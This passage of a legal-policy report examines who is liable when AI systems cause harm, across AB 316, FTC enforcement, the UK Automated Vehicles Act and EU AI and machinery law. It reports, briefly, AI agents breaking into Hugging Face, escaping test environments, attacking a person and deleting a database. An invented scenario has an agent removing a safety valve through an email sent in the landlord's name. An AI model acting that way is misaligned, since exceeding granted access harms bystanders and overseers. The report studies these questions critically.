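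The rulings concern different areas of law, so both could stand. A trademark claim may depend on whether a company is using a brand in its own advertising, which is not the issue when a summary accuses a publisher of fraud. But the two courts disagree about whose words users think they are reading. The Munich court's view is more convincing when the AI has invented a claim, because the claim then didn't come from another website.

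Grünecker finds the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that liability for every AI answer could lead companies to block too much. Scale is a serious problem for the Munich approach, because Google could not have people check every overview. Schneier, who supports the Munich ruling, calculates that Google's overviews could contain 16,000 errors a second, based on tests that found mistakes about 10% of the time. His figure assumes that every search produces an overview, and he accepts that most errors are harmless.

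The Munich judges suggested limiting the burden by requiring a check only after somebody complains. Google would then need only enough staff to handle complaints rather than read every overview. However, people would first have to discover falsehoods about themselves, and some of the damage might already be done. Schneier mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario because an overview falsely identified him as a sex offender.

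Schneier's main argument is that if a company could escape liability for mistakes in its summaries by using AI to write them, it would have a reason to replace careful writers with error-prone software. A company that hired people to write the summaries would be liable for their mistakes.

### The defence that California has barred

California legislated on the issue directly. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, passed its final votes by 78 to 0 in the Assembly and 38 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, and it has three clauses:

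- **Clause (a)** defines AI as a machine-based system, with any level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment.
- **Clause (b)** applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".
- **Clause (c)** keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. Defendants can also present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

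*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, says the California law's definition of AI covers everything from search engines to the most advanced models. The law also covers a wide range of defendants, from the company that trained a model to a shop that uses it to answer customers.

Legislators added most of clause (c) late. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records an amendment on 2 September 2025 that clarified which defences and evidence the bill would still allow. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that courts might read the earlier version as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to foreseeability or to someone else's fault.

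The amendment may have changed what the law achieves. In May, the Assembly committee quoted another committee's prediction that defendants would argue an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The final text expressly allows defendants to present evidence for this argument.

### An invented lawsuit under AB 316

Suppose a landlord in Fresno uses an AI agent to run a building's hot water and tells it to reduce the energy bill. One night, when electricity is cheap, the agent heats the water to 70°C to store energy for the next day. In the morning the water scalds a tenant. She sues the landlord and the software company that built the agent on another company's model.

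The agent clearly fits the definition in clause (a), and both defendants fall under clause (b). The landlord could try several arguments.

| The landlord's argument | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the temperature by itself, so the landlord did not cause the injury | No | Clause (b) bars it |
| The tenant burned herself on a kettle, not the tap | Yes | It concerns causation |
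| Nobody could have expected the agent to do this | Yes | It concerns foreseeability |
| The software company removed a temperature limit without telling anyone | Yes | It concerns another party's fault |

The tenant still has to prove her case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) notes that plaintiffs must establish every element of their claims, as before. It quotes a supporter of the bill, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, as saying that the bill does not make this any easier.

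She would probably win anyway. The landlord did not expect water at 70°C that morning, but courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Scalding is an obvious danger of giving software control over hot water, and the landlord could have fitted a cheap valve that mixes in cold water.

Now suppose the landlord had fitted the valve and the software company had tested the agent for a year in similar buildings. The agent works out that the valve wastes energy and emails a plumber in the landlord's name to have it removed. The plumber removes it, and the water scalds the tenant. Both defendants produce their test records and say nobody could have foreseen this.

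Clause (c) lets them say so. The tenant can reply that letting a heating agent send email at all was careless. If the jury rejects that argument, and she has no claim that can succeed without proof of fault, she gets nothing from either of them. The jury would then have accepted something very close to Matthias's second premise, that the people behind a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does.

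### How much the law changes

A company could describe the same event by saying "the agent acted on its own" or "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do." Because of AB 316, a competent lawyer in California will now avoid the first claim and look for evidence to support the second. The law would hardly matter if it changed only the lawyer's wording.

Clause (b) may also limit a defense used in negligence cases, where a defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's unexpected act came between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. If a careless builder leaves a ladder outside a house and an arsonist uses it to climb in and start a fire, the builder may not have to pay for the fire. The clause should stop a company from claiming that its AI's action was this kind of intervening act. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but it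 cannot win merely because the AI made the last decision.

The law may also affect how juries divide fault. Clause (c) mentions only the fault of a "person or entity", and an AI system is not a legal person, so a defendant should not be able to reduce its own share by assigning some to the AI. But the law does not specify who should get the AI's share, so jurors might still assign some of it to the victim, as in the mock-jury experiment.

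Claims that depend on intent remain difficult. The Assembly committee asks how the law of fraud, defamation or discrimination should apply when an AI is the source of the harm, and AB 316 does not settle the question. AB 316 bars a company from blaming its AI, but that does not prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive.

The Assembly committee called the barred defence "theoretical" and thought it unlikely to succeed in California even without the bill. But the Senate's floor analysis repeats a warning from the Senate Appropriations Committee that removing a defence might encourage people to sue and help some of them win. Both could be right, since a defence that would fail at trial can still deter a plaintiff who has to pay a lawyer to defeat it.

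TechNet warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability, but the final text does not. AB 316 stops companies from using a machine's autonomy alone as an excuse, although it does not make them compensate people for harm when nobody was careless. If the defendants were careful, the tenant in the second version of the story would bear the loss, whereas strict liability would compensate her.

The legislators had a reason to act before the defence became common. In a statement from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, Maggy Krell, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, pointed to chatbots that had coaxed children into harming themselves. As chatbots become more like people, juries may find it more plausible that a chatbot made its own choices, and the defence is easier to rule out before any court has accepted it.

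### The FTC's position on AI agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken a similar position without a new law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, accused companies of describing AI agents as if they were people in order to avoid liability. Ferguson said that if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

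This answer is sound in simple cases. If a business tells an agent to publish fake reviews, the business is responsible for them. But nobody told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, or told the agent in the Fresno story to email a plumber. When a tool does something nobody asked for, comparing it with ordinary tools is less helpful, because the hard question is who should have prevented it.

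Ferguson had earlier been reluctant to hold AI developers responsible. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid. He also argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool would stretch the agency's powers and discourage innovation. After he became chair, the FTC cancelled the order against Rytr.

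The two positions are compatible because both hold the person who gives the instruction responsible. Rytr's customers, not Rytr, would have posted the fake reviews. But neither position clearly settles who is responsible when a developer sells an agent, a customer gives it an innocent instruction and the agent deceives someone. Ferguson's remarks suggest that the customer should be, while the Rytr dissent gives the developer an argument that it should not be, at least until somebody shows that its product caused a substantial injury.

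The FTC has nevertheless begun to look at developers. Zweifel-Keegan wrote on 2 October that it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which OpenAI had asked to assess its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face intrusion. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls for agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed sending legal demands to both companies. Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

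An investigation does not mean that any of the companies broke the law, but it does improve accountability in Mark Bovens's sense. OpenAI had mostly explained the intrusion to reviewers it chose. The FTC, which it did not choose, can compel companies to hand over documents and can take them to court.

The FTC also avoids hacking law's problem with intent, because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving intent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it can also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House the same week the investigation became public, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. The risk of enforcement gives companies a reason to make fewer or weaker promises.

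Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied, and calls this a de facto federal standard. That label seems too strong for a conference remark, but a company without such logs would struggle to show investigators that it had supervised its agents.

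### Deployers who do not control the model

Critics object that rules like these can apply to a business that had no control over the AI. AB 316 covers anyone who "used" the system. The law firm Baker Botts points out that even a deployer with little insight into how the model worked cannot argue that the AI acted on its own. The industry group TechNet complained that the bill treated developers and users alike. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, wanted legislators to first work out how to balance the responsibilities of model developers, application makers and users.

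The objection is serious because the rulings against Air Canada and Google rest on different grounds. The Munich court stressed that only Google could influence its AI, whereas the Fresno landlord cannot retrain the model, read its code or stop the developer from updating it. Rivers ruled against Air Canada because it had put the chatbot on its own website, where customers were entitled to believe it. That reasoning applies to a business whether or not it controls the model, but it works best for false information given to customers, and the tenant did not rely on anything the agent told her.

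The better reason to hold the landlord responsible is that a deployer makes its own choices. The landlord gave an agent control over hot water, told it to save money and could have fitted a valve. A court can judge those decisions without knowing anything about the model. If the landlord made them carefully and the fault lay in the model, clause (c) lets the landlord argue that the harm was not foreseeable and that the software company was at fault.

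A defence can still be hard to use, because the landlord would need test records that the software company and the model's developer hold, and an expert to interpret them. Baker Botts advises businesses to check what documentation their suppliers provide and who must pay if the AI causes harm. A large hotel chain can negotiate those terms, but a landlord with one building usually has to accept what the supplier offers. AB 316 does not override a contract that limits the supplier's liability. If proving the software company's fault would cost more than settling with the tenant, the landlord will probably settle, and neither the software company nor the model's developer will have to explain anything.

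## The UK's Automated Vehicles Act: naming a responsible company in advance

After the scalding in Fresno, the tenant, the landlord and the software company would have to argue in court about who should have prevented it. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to settle that question for self-driving cars before they reach the road. It makes a named company responsible for how a car drives itself and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for that driving. By late 2026, most of the Act was not yet in force.

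### Why the law moves responsibility away from the person in the car

The Act largely follows the advice of the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend changes to the law. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2022) sums up the proposals, which drew on three rounds of consultation and 404 written responses.

Their main reason is what consultees called the "problem of passivity": people find it harder to watch a task than to do it, as Uber's safety driver showed. Self-driving technology improves by degrees, but a person either pays attention or does not. Once people are legally allowed to stop watching the road, it is unfair to blame them for missing something. The full report adds that manufacturers should gain a clear commercial advantage from building a car that is safe without a human watching it.

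The Law Commissions therefore rejected exceptions that other countries make. German law expects the user to respond to "obvious circumstances", and French law expects a response to emergency vehicles. But someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren, and even attentive drivers often cannot control a car after a tyre bursts. The user has to respond only when the car signals them to take over, and does not have to monitor it before then.

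A drawback of this clear line is that a user who happens to look up, sees a cyclist ahead and does nothing is as safe from prosecution for the car's driving as one who never looked up. That user may deserve blame, but a law that punished them would give users a reason not to look.

### The test a car must pass

A car passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means that the car's own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. Uber's test car would have failed because it relied on Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road.

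"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The government must write principles for judging this, with the aim that self-driving cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Consultees had suggested that the cars should be anywhere from 5% to 75% safer than human drivers, and the Law Commissions concluded that the choice was political. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules.

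The government judges each car for particular places and conditions, so it might authorise a feature for motorways in dry weather but not for city streets. The authorisation also specifies how the feature switches on and off, and a public register records which company is responsible. When an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, he had no such register where he could look up who was responsible.

### Three roles

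The Act divides responsibility among three parties:

- **The authorised self-driving entity** is the company responsible for making sure that the car continues to pass the test. It may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership between them. It must have a good reputation and enough money.
- **The user-in-charge** is a person in the car who could take the controls but is not driving, because the self-driving feature is on.
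- **The licensed no-user-in-charge operator** is an organisation that oversees journeys in which nobody has to be ready to drive, such as trips in a driverless taxi. It must detect problems and respond to them, although its staff need not watch the road.

The user-in-charge cannot commit an offence, such as speeding, running a red light or dangerous driving, through the way the car drives itself. The user keeps a driver's other duties, including being sober and licensed, insuring the car, making sure children wear seat belts, paying tolls and leaving the car legally parked. Someone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to do so loses the immunity.

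If the car does something that would be an offence with a human driving, the regulator can order the company to correct the fault, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Law Commissions did not want these penalties to be automatic. A driver who stops in a box junction gets a £130 fine, but if a self-driving car does so, the regulator would first ask the company why. A software correction could then stop every similar car from repeating the mistake.

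The regulator does not have to prove that the company was careless. The company can appeal on the ground that the offence never happened, that the operator caused it entirely, or that the penalty is unreasonable. It has no separate defence that nobody could have foreseen the car's behaviour, although California's AB 316 still allows that defence.

Under the Act, people face prison mainly for misleading the regulator. Giving it false safety information, or withholding information it requires, carries up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if somebody dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the information would have warned about. The government can require the company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to answer for its information. If the company commits one of these offences, the nominated person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions.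 This arrangement resembles the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed for autonomous weapons, but it is much narrower because the person answers for the company's honesty, not for every crash.

### One journey under the Act

Suppose the whole Act is in force and Amira is travelling from Leeds to London. Her car has a self-driving feature authorised for motorways. She switches it on and starts reading on the car's built-in screen. The car moves into the next lane and hits a motorcyclist.

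Amira has committed no driving offence. The company has to explain the lane change to the regulator, which can demand documents and summon the company's engineers for questioning. Amira's insurer pays the motorcyclist.

Suppose the car does not hit the motorcyclist but comes to a flooded stretch of road it cannot handle. It issues a **transition demand**, a signal telling her to take control within a set time, here 10 seconds. The car must keep driving safely until the time runs out, then alert her again and deal safely with the situation if she has not taken over. Who is responsible for a crash depends on when it happens.

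| Time of the crash | Does Amira answer for the driving? | Does the company? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds after the demand, before she takes over | No | Yes |
| 9 seconds after the demand, just after she takes over | Only if she drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have | Yes, for any offence the car committed before she took over |
| 15 seconds after the demand, which she ignored, when a lorry hits her stationary car | Yes, unless the car handled her failure less safely than its authorisation required | Only if the car did so |

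The second row is the hardest to judge. The Law Commissions give the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before its user takes over. If even a good driver could not have avoided a resulting collision, the user has a defence, which keeps them from becoming a moral crumple zone.

Amira must prove that the car was driving itself and that her time had not run out. She will need the car's records, which the company may hold. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share such data, but leaves the details to later regulations.

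### The insurer pays the victim first

An earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, covers compensation. If a car causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures. The motorcyclist does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective, but would receive less if partly to blame. Amira could also claim for her own injuries, unless the accident was entirely her fault for switching the feature on when she should not have. By comparison, Dillon Angulo waited more than six years for a verdict against Tesla.

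The insurer can then recover its money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. This leaves the expensive argument about software to two parties that can afford it. But the insurer has to show that the manufacturer was careless, that the product was defective, or that the victim could have claimed on some other ground. If it cannot, it bears the loss and will probably pass it on to its customers through their premiums. Motorists would then absorb the losses from learning machines that Matthias thought society would have to absorb.

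If Amira ignores the demand until her time runs out, the car may no longer count as driving itself, depending on how its authorisation defines switching off. The lorry driver might then have to prove that Amira was negligent, although her insurer would normally still pay.

### Objections to the Act

Ten seconds' warning may be too short for a user to take control. It is the minimum under international rules for one kind of motorway system and 50 times as long as the warning Vasquez got. But a car at 70 miles per hour covers more than 300 metres in that time. The Scottish Law Commission notes that a research review for the UK government found no single accepted figure, because the time people need depends on the road, their alertness and what they were doing. The Act sets no number but requires enough time for the user to prepare and take control, so the company has to justify the period it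 chooses. That seems better than fixing a number on weak evidence, if the regulator is willing to reject periods that are too short.

Some users will be unable to respond to a handover request. The Law Commissions recommended a specific defence in Scotland for someone who has a sudden medical emergency, such as a stroke, during the handover, but the Act's rules on immunity do not include this defence.

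Drivers may also overestimate what a car can do. Under the Act, the government will reserve certain words for marketing cars it has authorised as self-driving, and using them to market any other car will be an offence. The Law Commissions suggested "self-driving" and "driverless" among others, but not "Autopilot". A wider offence covers any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether a car can safely drive itself. Tesla's staged 2016 commercial would be an obvious target. Both offences carry up to two years in prison.

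Another worry is that a crash may leave no evidence, because collision sensors may not register a light impact with a pedestrian. Researchers asked members of the public about Molly, an imaginary girl hit by an empty self-driving car with no witnesses, and 99% said it was crucial for the car to record data about the event. The 2018 Act would not help Molly's family if nobody could show that the car had hit her.

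The most serious objection is that the company is punished too lightly. A human who kills someone by driving dangerously can go to prison, whereas a company whose car drives the same way faces a regulator. The Law Commissions preferred this because they wanted companies to learn from mistakes, and punishing engineers for a fault they had honestly reported would discourage reporting. But some consultees pointed out that the public wants to see bad driving punished. If a company discloses a weakness, the government authorises the car anyway and the weakness kills somebody, there may have been no crime. Some of the responsibility then belongs to the officials who accepted the risk, a possibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also raise.

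### What is in force

The rules on authorisation, penalties for companies and the user's immunity were not in force on 12 June 2026, according to the official text. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. These were still a draft when ITS UK, a transport technology association, commented on them in September (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026)). Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare, reports that the government aims for full implementation in 2027. The 2018 Act's insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but they cover only cars on a government list, which the 2024 Act will replace with its own authorisations.

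One part of the 2024 Act did take effect on 15 May 2026, letting companies apply for permits to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles. For services that resemble taxis, the local taxi licensing authority must consent, and it counts as consenting if it does not reply within six weeks. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for giving consent, including road danger, accessibility and how the cars interact with emergency services.

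London's first robotaxi service carries Uber passengers in cars that use technology from the British company Wayve. The cars have ordinary private hire licences rather than the new permits, so the law requires a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Until the immunity comes into force, that driver is in much the same legal position as Vasquez was.

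### Could the same method work for AI agents?

A car has one task, and regulators can test it on the roads where it will drive. No authority could test a general-purpose agent on everything it might do, from writing software to negotiating a lease. The Act's method would therefore suit an agent with a narrow job, such as paying a company's invoices up to £500. An authority could compare the agent's error rate with that of a careful and competent bookkeeper, and would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the underlying model.

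Regulators would need rules that an agent can break without intending anything. The Act treats the car's behaviour as if a human were driving, but assumes that nobody can prove what that human was thinking. This works because speeding and careless driving are offences whatever the driver had in mind. Hacking and fraud usually require intent, so the same clause would not cover OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Legislators would have to define the forbidden conduct without reference to intent, for example as entering a computer system without its owner's permission.

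The user's immunity would be harder to extend to AI agents. Amira chose a destination and had no influence over the lane change, but people who use agents shape what the agents do. The participants in the die-roll experiments who turned the dial towards profit would have welcomed immunity for the results. A user could reasonably have immunity if an agent committed a break-in unprompted, but not if it made a false report because the user's vague instruction had encouraged one.

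Some company would also have to accept responsibility. Cursor or Anthropic might register as the responsible company for a coding agent, and would probably charge more or restrict what the agent could do. Nobody would have an obvious reason to accept responsibility for an agent like MJ Rathbun, which ran on free software and switched between several companies' models. The Act makes it a crime to use an unauthorised driverless car and lets the police seize it. An agent on a home computer is much harder to find than a car, so websites and payment companies would have to refuse agents that no company had registered.

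Handovers, however, could work better for agents than for cars. A car on a motorway has to do something while it waits for its user to take over, but an agent can usually pause for a day without hurting anyone. The agent at PocketOS, for example, could have waited all weekend for permission to delete the database. But an agent has to recognise when it needs to ask, and ask before it does something irreversible.

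## The European Union's chain of duties for industrial AI

The UK's approach depends on one company accepting responsibility for a whole car. European Union (EU) law on industrial AI gives each company in a supply chain duties for the part it controls. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation set out what companies must do to make a machine safe, and the Product Liability Directive covers who pays if it injures somebody. (An EU regulation applies directly in every member country, while a directive tells each country what its own law must achieve.)

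### One injury and five parties

Suppose that in 2029, when all these rules should be in force, a factory installs an unfenced robot arm to stack crates. A camera system finds the crates and stops the arm when anyone comes within 1.5 metres. The system keeps learning from the images it collects. Some months later the factory buys orange crates, the same colour as its workers' jackets, and the system gradually takes longer to classify an orange shape as a crate or a person. When a worker called Ines walks over to pick up a fallen label, the arm stops too late and breaks her wrist.

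Five parties contributed to the accident:

- **The model supplier** trained the original vision model and knew that it was slow to recognise people whose clothes matched their surroundings.
- **The robot maker** built the model into the arm and left it free to keep learning.
- **The integrator** installed the arm, decided that it did not need a fence and chose the 1.5-metre limit.
- **The factory owner** changed the crates without asking anyone whether it mattered.
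- **The shift supervisor** saw the arm stop late twice in the previous week and kept the line running.

Nobody foresaw that orange crates would slow the system down, so Matthias might think it unfair to blame anyone. Regulators and courts applying EU law would mostly ask whether each company had met its own duties, and whether the machine was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

### Duties under the AI Act

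The AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the "provider" of a "high-risk" AI system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it keeps people safe in certain regulated products, or because companies use it for a sensitive purpose such as hiring.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* lists the provider's duties, beginning with a set of technical requirements. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises them, these cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as human oversight. The provider must also monitor the system after selling it and report serious incidents. For the robot, this would mean testing whether the cameras recognise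 people in different clothes, telling buyers about any weakness and collecting reports of late stops.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, overrule it and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the factory, the provider could fit a stop button and a display showing how long the system took to recognise each person. Nobody could have pressed the button fast enough to save Ines, but the supervisor might have stopped the line a week earlier after seeing the display.

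The factory owner is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers about the system before using it on them. The deployer must also stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, and two late stops in a week would probably be enough reason.

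These duties fall on the employer, not the supervisor. If managers had reprimanded the supervisor for every stoppage, the employer would have appointed someone without real authority. A court could not then treat the appointment as proof that the employer had met its duties.

Responsibility can also move from one company to another. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the model supplier had sold software for counting crates and the integrator had used it to detect people, the integrator would have become the provider.

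The original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. It is exempt if it clearly specified in advance that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give. A July 2026 change to the law will let regulators fine companies that break these duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

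A system's own learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original safety assessment. The gradual change in the arm's behaviour would therefore not have moved responsibility away from the provider. If the factory owner had retrained the system in a way the provider had not planned, the owner might have become the provider.

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes these obligations as "calibrated to their role and control over AI systems". This partly answers Matthias, because even if nobody controlled everything the arm did, the model supplier controlled its tests and the factory owner controlled who was in charge of the shift.

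### Machinery takes a different route

The AI Act will apply to the robot only indirectly. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery onto a list of products to which only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

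The change is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer by the French workplace-risk organisation EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that both laws could have covered.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, describes the protection as "relocated" and not dropped. That is fair for the provider's duties, because the Commission must carry over the technical requirements, including human oversight, and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. But the Commission need not carry over Articles 25 and 26, which include the model supplier's duty to share information and the factory owner's duty to appoint overseers with real authority.

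Older EU workplace safety laws fill part of this gap by requiring employers to assess the risks of their equipment, keep it safe and train the people who use it. However, these laws cover equipment in general and do not mention automation bias or an AI system's logs. EUROGIP cautions that how well the new arrangement works will depend on exactly what the Commission writes.

The robot maker could not avoid the AI requirements by describing the cameras as a productivity tool. The Omnibus excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

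The AI Act continues to apply directly to some other software in the factory. One example is a program that decides which workers to put at which station from records of how fast they work, because the Act treats many uses of AI in employment as high-risk. The main dates are now these:

| Date | Rules that start to apply | What they cover in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | Robots and software first sold from that date |
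| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New machines, including those that learn |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules on sensitive uses | The program that assigns workers to stations |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | The camera system on the arm |

The AI Act's rules on sensitive uses were originally due in August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The new dates also come with a grace period. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The maker of the station-assigning program therefore has a good reason to launch it in November 2027.

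In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the Omnibus mostly gave Brussels more time. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, also concludes that the extra time does not materially reduce the work companies face. The delay does matter for workers, because it postpones their protection as well as the paperwork.

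### Machines that change their own behaviour

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Its own rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" will apply before the Commission adds anything from the AI Act. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include dangers that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops in the way the manufacturer intends. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and record data about its safety-related decisions. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

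These rules limit the harm a learning machine can cause when it behaves unexpectedly, without requiring anyone to predict everything it will do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would similarly keep an unsupervised car in a dedicated lane. The robot maker could let the system learn about new crates but freeze the part that recognises people. It could also program the arm to slow down whenever recognition takes longer than usual. Either measure would probably have protected Ines, even though nobody had thought of orange crates.

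It is less certain that the rules cover a vision model that was trained before sale and has not changed since, because it uses machine learning but no longer evolves. Such a model can still fail in a scene unlike its training images, so excluding it would leave out much of the danger.

The company with the most legal responsibility may not know the most about the AI. A bare robot arm usually counts as "partly completed machinery", because it cannot do a specific job until somebody fits a tool and programs it. The integrator, the company that turns the arm into a working crate-stacking station, is the manufacturer of the finished machine. It must assess the risks, declare that the machine complies with the law and attach the CE mark needed to sell it in the EU. A small engineering firm may therefore have to vouch for a vision system that two other companies built.

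The factory owner would take over the manufacturer's duties if it substantially modified the machine in a way that made it more dangerous. Buying orange crates probably does not count as modifying the machine. The integrator's manual should have specified which crates the system could handle, and if the factory owner ignored that instruction, it would have broken its own duties as an employer.

### Standards and the organisations that check them

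The law states goals, such as a reliable control system, without saying how reliable or how to measure it. Harmonised standards supply the detail. A European standards organisation writes them at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a company builds its product to a listed standard, the authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. An authority can overturn this presumption with evidence that the product is unsafe. A company may use a different method, but it must then show that the method meets the law.

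The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, for example, divides the work between robot makers and integrators. The part for makers requires them to build reliable safety functions, such as speed limits and protective stops, and to tell buyers how quickly the arm can stop. The part for integrators requires them to assess the whole installation, including the tool, the load and the layout, and then test their safeguards. It now also includes guidance, previously published separately, for robots that work close to people.

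One safeguard is to keep the arm far enough away that it can stop before it reaches anyone. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the arm is moving towards Ines at 1 metre per second and takes 0.2 seconds to stop once it starts braking.

| | When the integrator tested it | After the change of crates |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a person | 0.3 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
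| Distance Ines walks before the arm stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 m |
| Distance the arm moves before braking | 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 m | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 m |
| Distance the arm moves while braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Minimum safe distance | 1.20 m | 1.98 m |

The integrator added 30 centimetres for measurement errors and set the limit at 1.5 metres, which was correct on the day of the test. With the same margin, the limit should later have been almost 2.3 metres. The calculation depends on a recognition time that the learning system can change. ISO 10218 deals mainly with robots and their surroundings, so following it would not prove that a vision system will keep recognising people quickly.

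Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. But if a machine relies on a self-evolving system for safety, the manufacturer must also involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. The notified body may examine the design documents and test a sample, or audit the manufacturer's quality system. This obligation applies even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard.

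Notified bodies do not monitor every product in use. The French company PIP sold certified breast implants filled with industrial silicone. In a 2017 case about them, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect the implants or make unannounced visits, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. Under the same approach, the robot's notified body would have no reason to return when the factory bought new crates, unless somebody reported the late stops. Manufacturers also choose and pay their notified bodies, which gives a body some reason to avoid being known as the strictest.

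European standards organisations missed the April 2025 deadline that the Commission originally set for delivering the AI Act's standards. The Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules, citing the shortage of standards and slow preparations by national authorities. After the Omnibus took effect, White & Case reported that many of the relevant standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still in development.

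The delay affects machinery too. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI existed under the Machinery Regulation. Until they do, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the new AI requirements, but only once those standards exist. For now, the integrator has to work out for itself what counts as a reliable vision system. A large robot maker can pay specialists to do this, but a firm with 20 engineers may have to guess or turn down the job.

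### What the injured worker can claim

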